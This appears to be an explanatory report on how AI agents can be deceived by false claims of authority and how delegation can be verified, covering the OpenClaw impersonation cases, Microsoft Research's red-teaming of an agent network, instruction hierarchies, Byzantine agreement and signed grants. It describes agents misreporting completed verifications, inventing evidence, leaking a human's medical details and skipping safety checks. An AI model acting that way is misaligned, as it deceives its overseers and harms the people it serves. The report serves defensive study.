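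The false owner fooled Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, but not Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. These results don't show which model is harder to fool, because the attacks were different. Ash saw its owner's name in a chat window, whereas Doug and Mira got an email from an unknown address with a dramatic story in it. If the attacks had been swapped, the Claude agents might have been fooled and Ash might have resisted.

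### The objection that OpenClaw has one user

OpenClaw's maintainers can reply that they did not intend their software to be used this way. In their security guidance as of May 2026, they assumed "one trusted operator boundary per gateway" (the gateway is the program that links agents to chat services) and did not claim to protect people who share an agent from one another. They wrote that if several untrusted people can message an agent that has tools, operators should treat all of them as sharing its authority to use those tools. By that standard, the participant who posed as Chris gained very little, because anyone whose messages reached Ash could already steer it.

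AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* (2026) summarizes a conference talk given that year by Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw. According to the summary, he said that a personal agent should take instructions only from its owner and that an agent in a group chat should run in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach. He objected to demonstrations that ignore this advice or deliberately widen an agent's privileges, and he wanted testers to disclose the configuration behind their results.

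In a later version of *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues say that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations and that the unrestricted command line departed from the default settings. They call their set-up "homebrewed". Their results therefore can't show that a properly configured OpenClaw agent would have lost its files. The original paper's description of the set-up does not include these disclosures.

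Still, the objection has limits. Telling an agent to take instructions only from its owner helps only if the agent can tell who the owner is, and Ash could not. People have also moved towards using the software in groups. By July 2026, OpenClaw supported group chats and shared agents among people who trust each other.

The more serious difficulty for Alice is that a boundary around her agents does not protect them from a compromised agent inside it. According to the September 2026 wording of OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an agent with tools and no sandbox can by default read and message the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway. The maintainers regard this as normal among parties that trust each other. If Alice ran her three agents on one gateway with those defaults, the purchasing agent could message the payments agent at any time. She could restrict which agents may message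 each other, or give each its own gateway, but the payments agent would still need to get information about purchases from somewhere.

The two sides may agree more than their dispute suggests. OpenClaw advises operators to decide first who can talk to an agent, then where it can act, and to assume that the model can be manipulated. The maintainers say that in most failures, someone messaged the bot and it did what they asked, which fairly describes most of what *Agents of Chaos* reports.

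### When the software trusted a display name

Operators who follow that advice give the gateway an allowlist of people whose messages may reach an agent. Ordinary software enforces the list, so nobody can persuade it the way the false Chris persuaded Ash. But in a series of versions, OpenClaw's software could identify people on the list by names that users could change.

OpenClaw simplified Discord names before comparing them, so two different names could come out the same, according to a March notice from the project carried in the GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has a Discord allowFrom slug-collision authorization bypass* (2026). A later notice from the project, which Corgea's *OpenClaw* reproduces, describes a simpler problem. A Discord user who could change their display name could match someone else's entry and receive the access meant for that person. OSV's *Duplicate Advisory*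 lists the flaw in versions before 2026.5.7 and rates its severity 8.1 out of 10. On July 2, 2026, the GitLab Advisory Database carried a notice about the same mistake on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it carried another about Matrix, an open messaging network.

OpenClaw had previously fixed a similar mistake in its Telegram connector. VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* reports that an automated code review then found the mistake in the connectors for five more chat services, because each connector had its own code for working out who was on the list.

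The Slack flaw could have caused harm, but OffSeq's *OpenClaw*, a page that tracks it, lists no known attacks that used it. An operator who had entered permanent IDs instead of names would have been at much lower risk. The impersonator would most likely have been a person with a chat account, although an agent with an account could have done the same. The OpenClaw software now lists name matching among its insecure or dangerous settings.

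Ash and the allowlist failed in the same way, although Ash runs on a language model and the allowlist is ordinary code. A tool gate is only as reliable as the identifier it checks. If Alice's gate identified her by her display name, it would accept an impostor using that name more reliably than a model would, because a model might reject the impostor based on other evidence.

### A network of more than 100 agents

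In the OpenClaw cases, the impersonators were people, but Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks in which agents made the false claims. The researchers tested an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a human, posted in a forum, messaged each other, traded goods and transferred a form of currency. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. They activated every few minutes without being prompted and had been interacting with one another for weeks before the tests.

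In one test, the attacker ran three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted the same target agents about an audit that did not exist and named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many of the targets complied. One handed over the names of five agents it had been messaging, with a summary of each conversation. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. A third target reported that it had already completed the verification, a claim the system's logs contradicted.

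The victims had tried to be careful, but the attacker had anticipated where they would look. Some agents refused, and one of them said that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research gives no count of either group, so we can't be more precise than "many".

A second test is closer to the case of Alice's company, because the false claim passed through an agent that the attacker did not control. The attacker falsely told this go-between that it had been assigned to help another agent settle in, and asked it to report back. The go-between introduced itself to the other agent in that role and, in its own words, expanded the attacker's short instruction into a friendly list of questions. Over five messages, the other agent disclosed its human's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and the go-between passed them on.

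After the first step, the target saw no trace of the attacker. The go-between had an honest history and a valid account, and it sincerely presented a made-up role. The payments agent would be in the same position if the purchasing agent had picked up the $9,000 approval from another deceived agent, and questioning the purchasing agent would only produce a sincere answer.

False claims also gained detail as they spread. The attacker got one agent to post an accusation against another in the forum and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents added invented evidence. One agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. The first agent's human had neither written nor approved the post, but it carried that agent's reputation. In other tests, agents forwarded invented security alerts to their own humans. This matters for any plan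 that relies on asking Alice, because she may be relying on her own agents to tell her what she is deciding about.

The disclosures and changed instructions really happened, but on a sandboxed internal platform, and losses to outsiders remain a possibility. Microsoft Research does not report results by model or a comparison with honest requests. The agents served different people, so they had less reason to trust each other than Alice's three agents have. A shared principal may make a false claim easier to believe, but it also gives the agents one person they could all ask about it.

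Some agents became more cautious without being told to. One wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post in the forum, and others later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Like Doug's warning to Mira, this shows that agents can pass on useful suspicion, though the researchers did not separate the post's effect from that of everything else the agents had seen.

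Microsoft Research recommends that models treat messages from other agents as untrusted input, that platforms check whether apparently separate sources are independent, and that operators record what each agent said and to whom. Such records would let Alice trace the $9,000 claim back to the agent that first made it, but they could stop the payment only if a person or system checked them before the money moved.

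## Can agents recognise a false claim without special credentials?

The payments agent has to decide about the $9,000 before anyone reads the logs, and the message includes no proof. The agent could give the message less weight because of where it came from, ask other agents what they know, or ask Alice herself. None of these steps requires cryptographic evidence from the purchasing agent.

### Training models to rank their sources

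Operating systems let only trusted code run in kernel mode, which gives full control of the machine. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) argued that applications built on language models were running every instruction as if it were in kernel mode, so a stranger's text could reach private data and functions. The paper proposed ranking the sources of instructions and having the model follow the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict.

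The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, applies this idea. The document's own root rules come first, then OpenAI's system-level instructions, then developers' instructions and then users'. Guidelines come below these, and context alone can override them. Tool results, the model's own earlier messages and quoted text have no authority, so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them.

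OpenAI published a revision of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. It reorganizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", but the revision adds manipulation by third parties to its short list of main risks. It also prohibits models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act, though a compromised purchasing agent, unlike an honest one, would not obey that rule.

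The 2025 version has five roles for messages (system, developer, user, assistant and tool), none of them reserved for other agents. The application assigns the role, so the programmers who connected Alice's agents decided how much authority the purchasing agent has, perhaps without noticing. If they deliver its messages as tool results, the messages have no authority. They might instead deliver them as user messages, a role that OpenAI also describes as a catch-all for data. The messages would then rank equally with Alice's own instructions, unless the software marks the text as quoted or untrusted. A later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal rank, so a model that followed the Spec perfectly would replace Alice's $5,000 limit with the purchasing agent's $9,000.

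Wrongly giving a message a privileged label does more harm when the model is better trained. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because models learn to give more influence to anything with a privileged label.

The purchasing agent is reporting Alice's decision, not giving an order, so even a correct label doesn't settle her case. If the model gave that report Alice's authority, the agent could gain her authority just by naming her.

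Ranking is more useful for protecting a rule than for judging a claim. If the company's standing instructions forbid payments to new accounts without Alice's direct confirmation, a message from the purchasing agent ranks too low to override the rule, whether or not the message is true. The explicit ban in Zhang's repair tests may have worked this way. The rule only helps Alice if she can confirm the payments she wants without going through the purchasing agent.

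Models also follow rankings imperfectly. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested what models do when two instructions conflict. When both were in one message, models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. That share fell when the instructions were in separate messages. Similarly, in Hu's stored notes, a warning had less effect when it came after the authorization. In the 2026 paper, every model followed the declared priorities less than 95% of the time, even when there were only two levels. Letting the Qwen model reason before it answered helped, but an attacker who fails once can usually try again.

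Instruction hierarchies with more levels are even harder for agents to follow. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on 853 coding and instruction-following tasks with up to 12 levels of privilege, and the leading models of April 2026 got about 40% right. Alice's company might need five or six levels to cover company policy, Alice, each of her agents and documents from suppliers. The tasks were deliberately difficult and did not involve false approvals, and models have improved since April, so 40% is a poor estimate of how well her payments agent would do.

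Researchers have also tried to make the labels harder for a model to overlook. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares three methods. The first puts a special marker at the start of each segment, the second adds a signal to every token's numerical representation as it enters the model, and the third, the paper's own, adds the signal to the representations inside the model. The paper ranks system and user instructions together at the top, data below them and the model's own responses last, so a report from another agent would have to count as either an instruction or data. OpenAI says its newer training method, IH-Challenge, improves ranking and resistance to prompt injection. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the company still concedes that its production models "do not yet fully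 reflect" the Spec. This work could make a model follow its labels more consistently, but it would not give the payments agent any more information about what Alice said.

### The Byzantine generals

If the payments agent can't judge the message alone, it might ask the planner. Computer scientists studied a problem of this kind long before language models existed. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked how the working parts of a computer system can agree when a faulty part sends different information to different places. They described the parts as generals camped around an enemy city. A commander sends an order to some lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

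1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

In the paper, the generals send "oral messages", whose content the sender fully controls. A traitor can therefore claim the commander said anything, as an agent can in an ordinary unsigned message.

With three generals and one traitor, no method works. For example, the planner could take the commander's place and pass Alice's spending limit to the other two agents. It tells the payments agent that the limit is $5,000, but the purchasing agent then says the planner told it $9,000.

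The payments agent can't tell which of the other two agents is the traitor. If the purchasing agent is the traitor, the planner told both of them $5,000 and the purchasing agent is lying when it reports $9,000. The planner is then loyal, so the payments agent must use $5,000 to satisfy condition 2. If the planner is the traitor, it told the payments agent $5,000 and the purchasing agent $9,000, and the purchasing agent is accurately repeating what it heard. The payments agent receives the same messages in both cases, so it must use $5,000 in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal purchasing agent that heard $9,000 from the planner must use $9,000. When the planner is the traitor, the two loyal agents therefore use different limits, which violates condition 1.

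Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They cite a rigorous proof and then extend the result to larger groups. Coping with *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so more than two thirds must be loyal. If a method let six generals cope with two traitors, three generals could use it by each playing two of the six parts. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The same bound holds even if the lieutenants only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

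Four generals can cope with one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what it received, and each then follows the majority of the three orders it has. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two true copies each. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, all the lieutenants end up with the same three orders, find no majority, and retreat by default. For a payments agent, the natural equivalent of retreating is to withhold the payment.

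This takes nine messages. With two traitors, the same method needs seven generals and 156 messages, because the lieutenants also have to pass on the reports they receive from each other. Software can send 156 short messages cheaply, but language models that read and answer each one would take longer and cost more.

With this method, Alice's agents could still all agree on the wrong limit, for example if the planner were deceived by a false invoice and told everyone $9,000. The method also assumes that messages arrive intact, that a missing message is noticeable and that each receiver knows who sent what. In the second Discord channel, Ash did not know who had sent what.

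Signatures make agreement much easier. Lamport and colleagues show that if nobody can forge a written message, the problem has a solution for any number of generals and traitors. In the three-party example, the purchasing agent would have to produce a $9,000 order signed by the planner, and the payments agent could dismiss the claim if it didn't. If the purchasing agent did produce one, the payments agent would know that the planner was the traitor, because the planner would have signed two conflicting versions of one order. The planner's signature still wouldn't show what Alice wanted, so the chain would have to include her signature too.

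### Two relays or three

Alice's problem is easier than the generals' in one way, because nobody suspects her of being the traitor. The payments agent only needs to find out what she said, although it may have to rely on other agents to tell it.

Suppose Alice separately tells the planner and the purchasing agent that she has approved $5,000. The planner reports this correctly to the payments agent, but the purchasing agent reports $9,000. The payments agent knows that at most one of them is compromised, but it can't tell which, because it would see the same disagreement if Alice had approved $9,000 and the planner were lying. It can protect the money by refusing to pay until they agree, but then a compromised agent could block any payment by contradicting a true report.

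Now suppose Alice also tells a bookkeeping agent. If at most one of the three relays is compromised, at least two report $5,000, and the payments agent can safely accept the majority report. The purchasing agent can neither get $9,000 approved nor stop the $5,000. An invented approval fails too, because the other two relays report that Alice has approved nothing.

In general, if at most *t* relays are compromised, 2*t* + 1 relays are enough, because at least *t* + 1 will tell the truth and at most *t* can lie. For example, five relays are needed to cope with two compromised ones. With only 2*t* relays, there could be *t* true reports and *t* false ones, and the receiver could not tell which to believe.

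Each agent that relays Alice's decision must have heard it from her directly. If the bookkeeping agent learned of the approval from the purchasing agent, it would honestly repeat the $9,000 figure, and the false claim would have a two-to-one majority. The payments agent would also have to know that the reports came from different agents. Microsoft Research's attacker exploited the same weakness by running three agents that vouched for one another.

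Nobody in the conversation can check the assumption that only a limited number of relays are compromised. If three agents read the same supplier's invoices, one hidden instruction could compromise all of them at once. Alice could reduce that risk by choosing relays that read no outside documents, but she would be paying for agents mainly to remember what she said. A shared record of her approvals would be simpler, provided that the purchasing agent couldn't edit it.

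### When several checkers make the same mistake

Agents that haven't heard from Alice can still give an opinion on whether the request looks genuine. Suppose three checkers each judge such requests wrongly 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong or if all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

If three independent checkers are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote among them is wrong 2.8% of the time. With five checkers, that falls to about 0.9%. But if the checkers all rely on one source that is wrong 10% of the time, they all make the same errors, and the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, however many checkers there are.

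Most real cases would fall in between. Suppose a shared weakness fools all three checkers in 5% of cases, and each checker also makes enough independent errors in the remaining cases to be wrong 10% of the time overall. The majority is then wrong about 5.8% of the time, mostly because of the shared weakness. Replacing one checker with something that has a different weakness, such as software that looks up the supplier's registered account, would probably help more than adding a fourth copy of the same model.

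Three copies of one model that read the same message are likely to make the same mistake. Different models may share it too, as all eleven of Hu's monitors did with bare claims of authorization. An attacker will also look for a claim that exploits a weakness the models share. The 2.8% figure is therefore close to a best case, and Doug and Mira, who both relied on the same Discord account, were much nearer to the 10%.

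### When each agent leaves the checking to the others

The arithmetic also depends on every checker actually doing the check. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents often check less when they are part of a team. Their software tasks compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the result showed which goal the agents had put first.

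With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models were not consistently worse teammates, though. In the other software task, where the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

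To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts. In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program on real data or notice that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents left the problem to a colleague or explained it away. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, but it shrank to four once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing. These behaviours explained less of the gap in the news recommender task, where they consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7.

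Extra reviewers did not reliably help, even when told to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not help either. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

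None of these agents was compromised or made false claims about a human, and all ran on Claude models, so we can't use the gaps to predict how often Alice's agents would miss a false approval. But the same thing could easily happen in her company. The planner might assume that the purchasing agent had confirmed the new account, while the payments agent assumed that the planner had. If Alice asked both for an opinion, both would approve the account although neither had checked it.

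Applying Srinivasan and colleagues' remedy would probably mean making one agent responsible for confirming new accounts and letting it stop a payment. That seems sensible, but it concentrates trust in that agent. If it were the compromised one, the others would have even less reason to check.

### Asking Alice on a separate channel

The payments agent could avoid most of these difficulties by asking Alice directly whether she approved sending $9,000 to the new account. She would say no, no matter how many of her other agents were compromised. The generals' problem is just as simple when the commander is loyal. Each lieutenant follows the order received directly from the commander, or retreats if none arrives, so it doesn't matter what the other lieutenants say. Lamport and colleagues use this as the starting point for their longer procedure.

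This check depends on a channel through which the payments agent can reach Alice, recognise her answer and notice if none comes. The agent should use contact details that Alice recorded in advance, because a phone number in the purchasing agent's message could belong to anyone. Alice must also reply directly to the payments agent, because an answer passed on by the purchasing agent would be another relayed approval.

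If the payments agent made 200 payments a week and asked Alice about each one, she would spend more than three hours answering, at a minute per payment. She would probably start approving them reflexively, as Reid and colleagues warn, well before the 200th. If the agent asked only about new accounts and amounts above an agreed limit, there might be five questions a week. The $9,000 request would trigger a question on both grounds. A compromised agent could still waste money through small payments to familiar accounts, but it would find it harder to collect any of that money.

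Some commercial agents already divide decisions in roughly this way. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that run continuously, while users decide what the agents may do on their own. It also lists a separate check before an agent acts. To help Alice, such a check would have to rely on something other than the purchasing agent's account of what she said.

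Checking with Alice can also cause delays. She may be asleep or on a plane when the question arrives, so her company has to decide beforehand what the agent should do if she doesn't answer. If the agent pays after an hour without an answer, an attacker only needs to wait until her flight takes off, but if it never pays without an answer, a real supplier may have to wait until she lands. For a new account, waiting is usually safer because a late payment is easier to put right than a stolen one. When a delay would be serious, as with payroll, the company could let a second person answer for her, but that person could then also approve a false claim.

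A hijacked channel is more dangerous than a slow one because it gives a wrong answer that seems reliable. The purchasing agent might have access to Alice's mailbox to deal with suppliers. If the payments agent confirmed payments by email, a compromised purchasing agent could read the question and answer as Alice. A phone call would avoid the mailbox, though Wang and colleagues warn that AI-generated speech can imitate an owner's voice. An approval button in an app that none of her agents can open would be safer, as long as nobody else had her phone.

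The payments agent could require confirmation on two channels. If an attacker had a 1% chance of controlling each channel, independently of the other, the chance of controlling both would be 0.01%. If both ran through the same phone, it could still be 1%. Requiring a second channel would also make it harder for Alice to approve genuine payments. If each channel were unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the other, nearly 10% of those payments would have to wait. That may be acceptable for a few large payments but would be a nuisance for routine ones.

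Finally, the question Alice sees needs to describe the actual payment. If the purchasing agent writes the question, it could ask her to confirm "the supplier payment you approved", and she might say yes, thinking of the $5,000. The payments agent's software should fill in the amount and account from the payment it is about to make. If Alice wants such payments to go through while she is on a plane, she has to approve them in advance, in a form the software can check without her.

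## How can a delegation be written so that the next agent can check it?

Alice can approve payments before she boards her plane by signing a grant, which is a statement of what an agent may do on her behalf. The grant may pass through several agents before it is used, so the payment software has to work out which parts come from Alice and whether they permit the payment. Computer scientists wrote rules for this kind of problem in the early 1990s, when the intermediaries were workstations and file servers.

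### "Says" and "speaks for"

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, set out a small logic of statements and built a working system on it. They call anything that can make a statement a principal, including a machine or a cryptographic key, so Alice's agents are principals in their sense too. Their main relation is "speaks for", and it has a simple rule:

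If A speaks for B, and A says *s*, then B says *s*.

The conclusion doesn't mean that B ever uttered *s*. It means that the receiver may proceed as though B had.

Now let *s* be "pay $9,000 to the new account". The purchasing agent has signed its false report, and the payment software has verified the signature. To get from the report to Alice's own word, the software would need this argument:

1. Purchasing says (Alice says *s*).
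2. Purchasing, when it quotes Alice, speaks for Alice on *s*.
3. Therefore, Alice says *s*.

The signature establishes only the first line. Lampson and colleagues treat such a report as the statement of a combined speaker, "purchasing quoting Alice", and note that whoever does the quoting "could be mistaken or lying". Without the second line, the argument shows only that this combined speaker made the statement. The words "on *s*" in the second line limit it to certain statements, because Alice may want the purchasing agent to speak for her about one supplier but not about salaries.

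A rule that Lampson and colleagues call handoff can supply the second line: if A says that B speaks for A, then B does speak for A. The statement has to come from the party whose authority is at stake. The purchasing agent can sign a statement that it speaks for Alice, but the rule doesn't apply because Alice didn't make that statement. If the agent reports that she did, the software has two unproven quotations instead of one. The chain has to include a statement from Alice that the software can verify without relying on the purchasing agent. If Alice signs the statement, the software can check her signature no matter who passed the statement along.

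Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, give the two situations different names. "Purchasing quoting Alice" requires no proof that she delegated anything, while "purchasing for Alice" requires her delegation certificate. In their terms, a speaker controls a statement if the receiver will accept it on that speaker's word. Alice's payment tool could list Alice as controlling all payments from her budget and "purchasing for Alice" as controlling payments to known suppliers. "Purchasing quoting Alice" would match neither entry.

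Suppose Alice lets the purchasing agent speak for her on office supplies up to $500, and the agent falsely reports that she approved $400 for toner. Under the logic, the software correctly derives "Alice says pay $400", even though she never approved it. A false report within the limits of a delegation has the same effect as a true one, so Alice should set those limits according to what she could afford to lose.

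### Restrictions that a holder cannot remove

The planner may want to give the purchasing agent part of its authority while Alice is away. In 2014, Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons, credentials that a holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. They use HMAC, a standard way to build a message authentication code from a hash function.

Suppose the payment tool has a secret key *k*. When Alice logs in and asks for a grant, the tool gives it an identifier, *id*, and computes a first code:

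sig₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*)

Each restriction *r* then produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

The tool adds Alice's restriction *r*₁, which is "this supplier only, at most $5,000, until Friday". It gives the planner the identifier, the restriction and sig₁, but not sig₀. The planner adds *r*₂, "at most $2,000", and computes sig₂. It passes on the identifier, both restrictions and sig₂, and keeps sig₁ to itself.

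When the purchasing agent presents the macaroon, the tool starts from *k*, recomputes the codes in order and compares the last one with sig₂. It then tests the request against every restriction on the list. To delete the planner's restriction, the purchasing agent would need sig₁, which it can't feasibly compute from sig₂. It can add a line that reads "at most $9,000", but the $2,000 limit still applies because the tool requires all the restrictions to hold.

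*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) notes in a survey of such credentials that anyone who can verify a macaroon is also a potential forger, a weakness macaroons inherit from message authentication codes. This hardly matters if the payment tool is the only verifier, since the tool can move the money anyway. It matters more if several services share the key.

Biscuit, a more recent format, avoids this with public-key signatures. A Biscuit token is a series of blocks. Alice's software signs the first block with her private key and includes a new public key in it. The holder receives the matching private key and can use it to sign one more block, which contains another new public key. An agent that receives a two-block token gets only the latest private key, so it can't cut off the second block and continue from the first. Anyone with Alice's public key can check the whole token but can't use that key to create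 one. The blocks state their limits in Datalog, a simple logic language that software can evaluate.

With either format, the planner still has its own wider credential, for $5,000. If an attacker compromised both agents, the planner could hand over that credential, but not one for $9,000, because it never had that much authority.

### Naming the human and the agent separately

Many online services already use OAuth, a framework that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. An authorization server issues the application a token, which the application presents to the service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another when it needs to call another service on the user's behalf.

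The standard distinguishes delegation from impersonation, which here is a right that someone has granted rather than a fraud. If the purchasing agent received an impersonation token for Alice, the token would identify only Alice to the payment tool. The tool could not apply a stricter rule to the agent than to her, and its records would show that she had made the payment herself. A delegation token names Alice as the subject in one field and the purchasing agent as the actor in another.

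To get a delegation token, the purchasing agent sends the authorization server one token that represents Alice and another that represents itself. The server validates both and decides whether to issue a combined token. Alice's token may include a field that names who is eligible to act for her, which the server can use to reject other agents.

If the planner acted for Alice before the purchasing agent did, the new token can record the planner as an earlier actor, nested inside the entry for the current one. But under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only", and a service must decide on access using only the token's main fields and the current actor. The planner's $2,000 limit therefore has to appear in the main fields of the purchasing agent's token. If the server records the planner's involvement but issues a token for $5,000, the payment tool has no basis in the token for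 enforcing the lower limit. Jones and colleagues allow the server to issue a narrower token but do not require it to, so whether the token is narrowed depends on how the company sets up its server.

The rule can also hide a suspect agent behind a trusted one. Suppose Alice's company has told the payment tool to refuse the purchasing agent, which then persuades the planner to make the payment. The planner is now the current actor, and the purchasing agent appears only in the history, which the tool has to ignore. The same thing happened without tokens in Microsoft Research's test, where an honest intermediary passed on an attacker's request.

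Token exchange can record the original chain of authority in nested entries, so Prakash goes too far in writing that it leaves no record. The standard does lack common rules for building, preserving or validating the chain, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Their draft offers two levels of evidence. At the lower level, the authorization server vouches for the sequence of actors. At the higher level, each actor also signs a proof of its own step, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the server alone.

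The draft is still a work in progress, and it does not cover business authorization. Even a perfect record that the planner and the purchasing agent both took part would not show that Alice agreed to $9,000.

### Tying a credential to its holder

The simplest OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. If the purchasing agent's token ends up in a log file, anyone who reads the file can use the token until it expires.

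An issuer can prevent the use of a copied token by binding the token to a key. The agent creates a key pair and gives the issuer the public key, and the issuer puts a hash of that key in the token. The agent keeps the private key and uses it to sign a short, fresh statement with each request. The service checks that the signature was made with the key bound to the token. A thief who has copied only the token can't produce that signature.

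Every token exchange has to preserve the binding. A blog post, *standardize act across assertion grants and jwt access tokens*, points out that if the authorization server accepts a bound token but leaves the binding out of the one it issues in return, the next service has no binding to enforce. The related draft standard, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), specifies how to bind keys for the agent that presents the token and for earlier agents in the chain.

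Binding keeps out thieves, but it doesn't help when the holder itself is compromised, because the holder still has its private key.

### Following the $5,000

All of these mechanisms can work together in Alice's company. Suppose her software signs a grant that names the planner as its holder and permits payments of up to $5,000 to one supplier's registered account until Friday. The planner signs a second grant that names the purchasing agent as its holder and permits up to $2,000 to the same account until Wednesday. On Tuesday, the purchasing agent signs a request to pay $9,000 to a new account and sends it to the payments agent with both grants. The tool gate makes these checks:

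| Check | What the gate finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did Alice sign the first grant? | The signature matches her public key | Pass |
| Did the holder of the first grant sign the second? | The first grant names the planner, whose signature matches | Pass |
| Is the second grant within the first? | $2,000 is less than $5,000, the account is the same, and Wednesday is before Friday | Pass |
| Did the holder of the second grant sign the request? | The second grant names the purchasing agent, whose signature matches | Pass |
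| Are both grants still in force? | It is Tuesday | Pass |
| Is the amount within the limit? | $9,000 is more than $2,000 | **Fail** |
| Is the payee the permitted one? | The account is new | **Fail** |

Every signature is genuine and the two grants are consistent with each other, but neither covers the request. The gate doesn't have to decide whether the purchasing agent is lying or whether its explanation for the new account is plausible.

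Tampering with the grants would only make a different check fail. If the purchasing agent changed $2,000 to $9,000, the planner's signature would no longer match. If it wrote itself a third grant for $9,000, that grant would be wider than the second. If it left out the planner's grant and presented only Alice's, the holder named in the grant would be the planner, not the purchasing agent.

The gate would also reject the request if Alice really had agreed to $9,000 on the phone, because it accepts only signed grants. She would have to sign a new one. A company that adopts this system gives up informal approvals for whatever the gate protects, and has to make signing easy enough that people don't try to bypass the gate.

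The table also covers only one payment. The purchasing agent could make three payments of $1,900 to the registered account, each within its limit, and spend $5,700, which is more than the $5,000 Alice gave the planner. Or the planner could issue $2,000 grants to four agents, which together could spend $8,000. Attenuation limits each grant but not their sum. To keep total spending within $5,000, the gate has to keep a running balance for Alice's original grant and subtract every payment made under it, whichever agent asked.

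### Who signs each step

Recent designs for AI agents combine these older mechanisms. They differ mainly in whether the human, each agent in turn, or a central service signs a delegation.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the human signs the delegation. It builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets services identify a logged-in user. One token identifies Alice and another describes the agent. Alice then signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can include limits and an expiry time. Any service that trusts her identity provider can check all three.

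South and colleagues consider natural language too ambiguous to enforce. They would have a language model translate Alice's instructions into structured rules, which she would review before ordinary software applied them. Her review matters because the signature would protect the wrong rule if the model turned "up to $5,000 this week" into "up to $5,000 per invoice" and she missed the change.

The design is weaker at handling requests between agents. In one example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for data and describes the permissions for the request. The accounting agent replies with a structured version of those permissions, which either the user or the project management agent approves. A compromised project management agent could describe the permissions falsely and then approve the result. To prevent that, the accounting agent would need to check the user's signed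 delegation token or have the user approve the structured version.

They also see a legal benefit. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be responsible for its agent's unauthorized act if an outsider reasonably believed the agent had permission. It is uncertain how courts will apply this to AI agents, but a supplier that can check a grant has less need to rely on apparent authority.

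In Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), each agent signs the authority it passes on. AIP uses an ordinary signed token for a single step and a Biscuit token for longer chains. The human or their system signs the first block of the Biscuit token, which sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. In the paper's example, the first block allows searching and email for 30 minutes on a $5 budget, and the next agent passes on only searching and a $1 budget. The agent that finishes the work can add a signed account of the result, though Prakash warns that this is only the agent's own claim unless someone else checks it.

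Every AIP delegation must also include a reason, which helps auditors. Verifiers reject a token if the reason is blank, but they don't otherwise check it. A compromised planner could write "Alice approved $9,000 this morning" and sign it. The signature would protect the false claim from tampering, and a payments agent whose model read it might well be convinced. The gate should take its limits from the structured fields and ignore the reason.

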